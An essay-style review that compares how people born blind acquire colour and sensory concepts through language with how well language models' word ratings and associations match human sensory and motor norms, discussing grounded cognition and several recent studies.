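Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child, Kelli, who knew by the age of four that physical things have colours and that people can perceive colours only by sight. Their findings suggest that the philosopher John Locke was wrong to believe that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" described their texture. Blind adults also know that orange is like red and unlike blue, and BERT's embeddings partly reproduce this pattern.

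A 2021 study by Kim, Bedny and their co-workers separated knowing an object's colour from understanding how colour works. Sean Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, describes the two main questions it asked blind and sighted people: what colour a kind of object commonly is, and how likely two objects of that kind, picked at random, are to be the same colour. Sighted people agreed with one another more than blind people did on the first question, but the two groups gave similar answers to the second. Both thought that two bananas or two fire engines would probably match and that two pairs of trousers might not. They also gave similar reasons, appealing to nature or growth for fruit and to people's purposes for manufactured things.

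Blind people could give a sensible explanation even when they had the colour wrong. Some said that polar bears are black so that they can absorb heat in the cold, while nearly all sighted people said that white fur hides them in the snow. Emma Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that blind people made similar inferences about new objects, using only the category each belonged to. They couldn't have remembered these answers, because researchers had just invented the objects.

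Hauptman, Keil and colleagues followed this up by asking 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people to judge how many colours objects have. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), they argue that blind people use what they know about causes to work out how things look.

Some associations with colour don't follow from any such theory. Sighted people, for example, tend to judge red as heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age make the same judgment, but less strongly. Language could explain why both groups make the association, and visual experience could explain why it is stronger in sighted people.

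The 2025 study *Learning about color from language* investigated another case, the association of red with heat and blue with cold. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, people born blind have this association too, and the researchers looked for its source in word embeddings. This approach can show that text contains enough information to teach the association, but not, by itself, that a blind person learned it from text, since they might also have felt hot water while a friend called the tap red.

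Kim and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which blind people gave less weight to colour than sighted people did when judging how similar everyday objects are, even if they knew, for example, that bananas are yellow. The two groups' judgments still had a correlation above 0.88. On a conceptual role theory, a fact that plays a smaller part in someone's thinking contributes less to the concept. A blind person's concept of a banana would then differ slightly from a sighted person's even if the two agreed on every fact about bananas. A language model's concept could also differ from a sighted person's, even if the model answered questions about bananas perfectly.

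### Whether concepts reuse the senses

People born blind understand colour words far better than they should if meaning depended on reliving what one has seen. *Grounded cognition* is a research programme in psychology based on a view close to this one. Its central claim, as Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025) explain in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, is that people represent a concept by reactivating states they were in when they experienced the thing. On this account, thinking of an apple partly brings back the sight of red, a sweet taste and the crunch of a bite. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, this is sensorimotor rather than referential grounding.

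Friedrich and colleagues describe two leading theories. According to *perceptual symbol systems*, the mind keeps fragments of past perceptions and recombines them, so hearing "there is a cup on the table" brings back the shape of a table and the colour of a cup. According to *conceptual metaphor theory*, people understand abstract things through more concrete ones. For example, we speak of Christmas approaching, as though time were movement through space. Brain imaging offers some support, since understanding the word "kick" involves areas also active in kicking.

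Abstract words are the obvious difficulty for grounded cognition. Trott cites Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter's calculation that any five words of ordinary speech have a 95% chance of including one at least as abstract as "freedom". Its supporters reply that experience includes emotions, bodily feelings and awareness of one's own thinking. For example, someone could ground "true" in the experience of expecting a cup on the table and then finding it there, but it is harder to say what experience would ground "maybe".

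Friedrich and colleagues support the programme but think it has stalled for two reasons. Its theories are unclear, and researchers often use different names for the same theory or don't make clear how much of a theory they accept. The experiments are also unsystematic, because researchers developed elaborate theories before anyone had established the basics. Friedrich and colleagues propose going back to two claims, that people reactivate earlier experiences and that they use concrete concepts to represent abstract ones, and adding detail only as evidence requires it. This would make the programme easier to test, but it wouldn't establish whether reactivation is necessary for understanding. Trott thinks there is considerable evidence that reactivation happens but much weaker evidence that it is necessary. He also mentions people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will but understand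 language well.

When sighted people recall that roses are red, they use parts of the visual system that also respond when they see colours. Wang, Bi and colleagues, in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), compared sighted people with people blind from birth or early life. A region towards the front of the left temporal lobe supported knowledge of objects' colours in both groups, while some other regions did so only in the sighted. They concluded that the brain holds such knowledge in two forms, one derived from the senses and the other from language and reasoning, and sighted people appear to have both.

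Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, report a similar contrast. The similarity between colours was reflected in visual cortex activity in sighted people, but in the activity of areas associated with language in blind people. Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, compared words for things blind people can't perceive, such as "rainbow", with words for things they can feel and hear, such as "rain". Responses in the front part of the temporal lobe depended on whether the person could perceive the thing. So the other senses still affect how a blind person's brain handles a word.

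The two forms of knowledge may also depend on each other. The 2025 study *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* concludes that visual areas need a connection to the language system to represent what people know about objects' colours. If that is right, even a sighted person's knowledge that roses are red depends partly on the language system.

Activity in a visual area is also weaker evidence than it seems that a person is reliving something they saw. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) cites several studies in which visual areas were active in blind people too. For instance, some areas that respond to scenes are active when a blind person imagines finding their way around. Those areas can't be replaying anything the person saw, so they may process the layout of places, however the person learned it.

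According to Friedrich and colleagues, most researchers in the field now hold the hybrid view that people use both sensory and non-sensory representations. But Friedrich and colleagues are stricter about language models. They argue that a model doesn't know what "red" means because the word is related only to other words, such as "sunrise", "wine" and "communist". For people, they write, the colour of an apple "is the experience of red".

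By that standard, a person born blind wouldn't know what "red" means either. Friedrich and colleagues could accept that a blind person doesn't know what red looks like. But the blind person can still use the word to talk about the colour, explain why stop signs are all red, and be wrong about whether a particular car is red. Externalists would expect this of someone who belongs to a community that can see. The evidence therefore counts against requiring experience of red in order to refer to it, so a language model's lack of that experience can't be a sufficient reason to deny that its word "red" refers.

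### How far the comparison with a base model goes

A person born blind lacks only one sense, whereas a base model has none. Locke thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description because they already knew shapes by touch. Touch may also explain why Kim's blind participants did better on shape than on colour, a possibility Kim and colleagues say they can't fully rule out. Kelli knew that milk is white and that her dog was golden, but she had presumably tasted the milk and stroked the dog, so she only had to learn from language that things she already knew also had a colour.

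Differences between blind and sighted people also depend on whether they can handle the thing a word names. In the preregistered study *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), participants conveyed word meanings through silent gestures. Blind people produced relatively fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to manipulate, but about as many for objects people use with their hands. The difference was greatest for animals. Touch can't explain everything blind people know, because they share knowledge with sighted people about animals few of them have touched, such as rhinos. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) treats this shared knowledge as a sign that language supplies some of it. But blind people who hear that a rhino is a large animal with thick skin may understand the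 description partly through having skin themselves and having touched other animals.

Harnad can accept these findings, because for someone born blind, "red" would be like his example of "zebra", a word learned through other words. The research supports his claim that description can extend a vocabulary beyond what a person has perceived. It doesn't test his claim that some words must first have a link to sensory experience, because every participant knew thousands of words with such a link.

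Blind people also learn from people who answer them. A blind child who thinks hippos are furry can say so and be corrected, and can ask why anyone would paint a fire engine red. A base model is trained on records of other people's conversations, and nobody replies to it. Post-training gives a chatbot some correction, but this usually comes from raters who judge its answers rather than from someone who shares its surroundings.

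People born blind and language models also differ in what they start with. People born blind judge some birds and mammals differently from sighted people, but *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that their brains still have regions specialised for living things. Some of that organisation may come from evolution rather than from anything they have heard. A base model starts with random weights, but it trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which might make up for some of what it lacks.

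*How important is language for human-like intelligence* (Lupyan et al., 2026) argues that a powerful enough learner, "whether biological or artificial", acquires a compressed model of the world from language. Evidence from blindness supports part of this claim, since blind people learn a good deal from language about properties they can't perceive. But they lack only one sense, and no human case shows what a learner with no senses, such as a base model, could acquire from language. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, learned the word "water" through touch, when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other.

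## How closely models' word knowledge matches people's

Psychologists often ask people to rate words, for example on a scale from 0 to 5 for how much they experience the thing named by smelling it. A language model can answer the same questions, although it has never smelled anything. Researchers compare the answers to see which parts of people's knowledge a model has picked up, and whether training on images fills any gaps. Most of the models tested are chatbots rather than base models, so the results reflect post-training as well as next-word prediction.

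### Ratings of thousands of words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used two large collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on features that don't name a particular sense, such as how good or bad, exciting, or easy to imagine a thing is. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses (the usual five plus interoception, which covers feelings inside the body such as hunger) and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The sensory and motor comparisons used the 4,442 words that appear in both collections.

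The researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, which had learned from text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images. They first correlated each model's ranking of the words with the average person's. For how good or bad a thing is, the correlation was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. Correlations were above 0.5 for most other non-sensory features. All four models did significantly worse on the sensory and motor features.

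Xu and colleagues then compared how closely a model agrees with an individual person with how closely two people agree with each other. The table gives the number of features on which they found no good evidence that the model agreed less.

| Features | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

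GPT-4 passed this test for four of the six senses, so the paper's title fits the other three models better. The test is also fairly easy to pass. If two people differ from the typical answer in opposite directions, a model that always gives the typical answer will be closer to each of them than they are to each other.

Xu and colleagues also compared words using all of their sensory ratings at once. Pasta and roses both have a smell, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count as well. They measured how closely the similarities between words in each model's ratings matched those in people's ratings. The OpenAI models matched people almost as closely on the senses as on non-sensory features, but much less closely on actions. The Google models matched people much less closely on both senses and actions than on non-sensory features.

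Xu and colleagues suggest that actions are hard for models because people rarely describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of actions depends more on having a body. People also agree less about actions, so there may be less of a pattern to learn. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) found that one person's ratings correlated with everyone else's at 0.64 on average for the senses, but only at about 0.5 for actions. The Lancaster participants also saw a picture of the body parts, while the models got a description in words. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), a similar comparison, left out the action ratings because of these pictures.

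### Whether images made the difference

To find out whether images had helped, Xu and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings on each feature followed their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 tended to improve more over GPT-3.5 on features more closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. In the comparison between Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26%.

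In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) conclude that vision adds to the knowledge of words we get from language. They propose similar comparisons for hearing and smell, since some senses may contribute little.

However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its access to images. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, cite an estimate that GPT-4 has ten times as many weights. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images, and some of their results point to another cause. In the comparison with individual people, GPT-4's largest gain over GPT-3.5 was on taste, the feature least related to vision. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performs about as well as GPT-4.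 DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, so if it also performs as well on the vision-related features, a model can reach GPT-4's level without images.

Lee and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are probably similar in size. GPT-4o also handles sound and video, but on 3,611 of the Lancaster words it matched people no better than GPT-4 did. Its smaller relative GPT-4o-mini accepts images too, yet *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.08 between its vision ratings and people's. Images may still help, but access to them doesn't guarantee humanlike ratings, even for vision.

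All of these models are now old. Xu and colleagues questioned the OpenAI models in mid-2023, and Trott and Bergen expect later models to do better than GPT-4. Researchers in Osaka found fairly strong correlations between models' and people's ratings of 695 words that children learn early, on features such as concreteness, according to Asia Research News (*Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?*). In the most recent test, *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 751 nouns on 14 features. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better. In two small Gemma models that the researchers examined more closely, agreement with people on sensory features was still far below the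 human level.

### Missing knowledge or a different way of answering

A model may give a word an odd rating because it lacks some knowledge or because it uses the scale differently from people. Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, found that the surrounding words strongly affect how well models' ratings match people's. The original Lancaster lists mix words of all kinds. Kello and colleagues made new lists, each containing words that people had rated similarly for vision, and began every list with five highly visual words. Across four models, the average correlation with people's vision ratings rose from 0.35 to 0.61, and for GPT-4o it rose from 0.38 to 0.70.

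Some of this gain may come from the sorting, since grouping a word with other highly visual words gives a clue to how people rated it. But the result also suggests that a poor score can reflect uncertainty about how to use the scale.

Wu and colleagues' main experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words and another on ratings of Dutch words, then tested both on a separate set of English words. They measured how closely the similarities between words in each copy's ratings matched those in people's ratings.

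| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.19 |
| Trained on Dutch ratings | 0.58 |
| Trained on English ratings | 0.72 |

The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the copy trained on them also matched people better on actions, improving from about 0.1 to 0.35. The match on taste improved least, perhaps because people rate most words near zero for taste, which leaves the model little to learn from.

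The model can't have learned from ratings of a few thousand words how the things named by other words look, sound or smell. More likely, it learned to express on the rating scale what it had already picked up in earlier training. Wu and colleagues' results from a third copy, trained on sensory judgments in a question-and-answer format, support this reading. Its correlation with people's ratings for touch rose from 0.32 to 0.53, while the copy trained on English ratings reached 0.83. On five of the 11 features, it did no better than the original model. If the training had given the model richer concepts, the benefit should have carried over better between formats.

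Wu and colleagues say that training reorganised the model's representations, because the words whose ratings best matched people's before training were not the ones that matched best afterwards. But learning to use a rating scale could also change some ratings much more than others.

### What models list without being asked

In a freer task, Chlapanis and colleagues also asked each of their 21 models to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, creativity or a feeling of awe. The researchers used another language model to sort the answers into four kinds: sensory or motor, emotional or internal, social, and verbal association. For each kind, they checked whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also drew many from each model.

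No model's average correlation with people was above 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models listed more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. They resembled each other more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

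The comparison overstates the gap between a model and a person. Averaging a group's answers removes individual quirks, so one person's lists would also match a group's lists less closely than another group's lists would. In the first experiment, the human data came from German words, while the models saw English translations. The second experiment didn't have this problem and gave much the same result, so translation is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The sorting is also unlikely to be the main cause, because the figures barely changed when the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand.

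The models probably didn't lack the knowledge either, since they did much better when asked to rate words on similar properties. In the Gemma models, the researchers found internal features whose activity correlated with people's ratings, often at 0.6 to 0.8. Some of these features corresponded to senses on which the models' own ratings were poor. Strengthening a feature related to social life also led one model to list more social properties.

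Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the models' preference for verbal associations to next-word training. Post-training could be another cause, because developers train chatbots to give informative answers. A chatbot asked about "art" may therefore produce something like a dictionary entry where a person would mention a favourite concert. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help separate these explanations.

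### The same word in different sentences

Another weakness of single-word ratings is that most words have more than one meaning. A fish market has a strong smell and a stock market doesn't, so a rating for "market" depends on which one the rater has in mind. Trott and Bergen collected ratings for 112 words in four sentences each. They found that people's ratings of isolated words mostly reflect the more dominant meaning. If people rated "table" as furniture and a model rated it as rows of data, the model would seem to know less about furniture than it does.

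Presenting a word in a sentence doesn't remove all the differences between models' ratings and people's. In Trott's earlier work with the same sentences, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.45 to 0.75, with higher correlations for the senses than for actions. GPT-4's ratings were sometimes closer to the human average than individual people's were.

Trott and Bergen also used the ratings to predict how closely related people think two uses of a word, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", are. They compared the difference between people's sensory and motor ratings of the two uses with the distance between a language model's embeddings of them. For all 12 of the smaller models they tried, the two measures together predicted people's judgments better than the embedding distance alone. People's judgments therefore reflect something that this distance misses. The embeddings might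 still contain that information in a form that a single measure of distance can't capture.

### Pictures that fit a sentence

Some experiments test for sensory knowledge that people use without being asked to. In one, people read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, then see a picture of an eagle and say whether the sentence mentioned one. The right answer is yes whether the pictured eagle's wings are folded or outstretched, but people tend to respond faster when they are outstretched, as the sentence implies. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, reanalysed several experiments of this kind and found that people responded about 47 milliseconds slower when the picture didn't match what the sentence implied.

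They then looked for a similar effect in ImageBind, a model that builds on CLIP and represents text, pictures and sounds in one space. They tested whether a sentence's embedding was closer to the embedding of a matching picture or sound than to that of a mismatching one. To find where any failure arose, they also wrote plain descriptions, such as "The nail was horizontal", and compared these with the original sentences and with the pictures and sounds. The table shows where they found an effect.

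| Implied feature | Example | Sentence and picture or sound | Sentence and plain description | Plain description and picture or sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | An eagle in the nest or in the sky | yes | yes | yes |
| Colour | Coffee with or without milk | yes | no | yes |
| Orientation | A bat held high or swung at a ball | no | no | yes |
| Size | A bottle in your fridge or at the end of the counter | no | no | no |
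| Volume | A baby crying next to you or down the hall | no | no | no |

The result for orientation is the most informative. ImageBind connected "horizontal" with pictures of horizontal things, but it didn't connect hammering a nail into a wall with the nail being horizontal. It could match the word to a picture but didn't infer one sentence from another, which is the reverse of what people usually suspect of language models. The test may have missed an effect for colour because it had only 12 sets of sentences and pictures for it.

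Even where ImageBind showed an effect, the differences in similarity were only about 0.01. Its similarity scores helped predict people's reaction times for shape, but people still responded faster to matching pictures after Jones and colleagues controlled for those scores. GPT-2, which learned from text alone, showed no effect for any feature when they compared its representations of the sentences with those of the plain descriptions.

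Jones and colleagues also tested whether models that combine words and pictures more closely behave more like people. ViLT, which processes the two together from the start, predicted people's reaction times for shape better than a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred times as many captioned pictures. But BridgeTower, which also lets words and pictures influence each other, did worse than CLIP.

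These models are small by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence about what a chatbot with vision can do today. Their successes matter to the debate about grounded cognition because psychologists have often taken the human effect as a sign that people relive what they read about. If a model can produce a similar effect just by learning which captions go with which pictures, the effect alone doesn't establish that people do this.

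### What a match would mean

When Xu and colleagues asked the models how much "you" experience a thing by smelling it, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers changed "you" to "human beings". The human participants were therefore reporting their own experience, while the models were answering a question about people. Someone born without a sense of smell could answer the models' question well after reading enough about smells. In Marconi's terms, the test measures inferential competence about the senses. Recognising a rose by its smell would take referential competence, which no questionnaire can test.

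A model might also have seen the published ratings during training. Kello and colleagues argue that their four models weren't recalling them. The models answered mostly in whole or half numbers even when invited to use decimals, and their ratings changed with the surrounding words. They were also poor at estimating how long people take to start reading a word aloud, although these times have been published for decades. These results are good evidence against exact recall, but the published ratings could still have influenced what the models learned.

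Ciaccio and Rinaldi argue that if ordinary language already carries rich information about the senses, it is hard to tell which part of a person's answer comes from experience and which from language. A close match therefore doesn't show that people and the model learned the answer in the same way.

A mismatch is easier to investigate, because researchers can ask about the same knowledge in several ways. If a model gives "soap" a low rating for smell, they could ask it whether someone could find soap in a dark room by smell, or have it describe an unlit bathroom. If it went wrong every time, its concept of soap would probably differ from ours, but if only the rating was odd, the rating scale would be the more likely cause.

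Some accounts of meaning predict more about these tests than others do. Grounded cognition holds that concepts consist of reactivated experience, so it predicts that models will do worst on the senses and on actions, as most of Xu and colleagues' results show. GPT-4's good match on taste is harder to explain on this view, since neither text nor pictures gave it any experience of taste. Harnad could accept either outcome, since a textbook can describe the taste of lemons accurately without being connected to lemons.

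Piantadosi and Hill would expect models' word knowledge to match people's partially, and to match it better as models improve. The ratings fit this expectation well, but the free lists fit it less well because they showed no such improvement with model size. If what a word readily brings to mind is part of its conceptual role, a model that can rate "art" for emotion but never mentions awe has a somewhat different concept of art from people's, even if it knows the same facts.

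Externalists have no reason to expect a match. On their view, how closely a model's smell ratings match people's wouldn't show whether its word "rose" refers to roses. The results matter more to Søgaard, who relies on the relations among a model's representations. If he is right, words that a model arranges differently from people should be harder to pair with the right things. Researchers could test this by matching words to pictures without labelled examples, then checking whether the words with the least humanlike ratings are also the ones matched to the wrong pictures.
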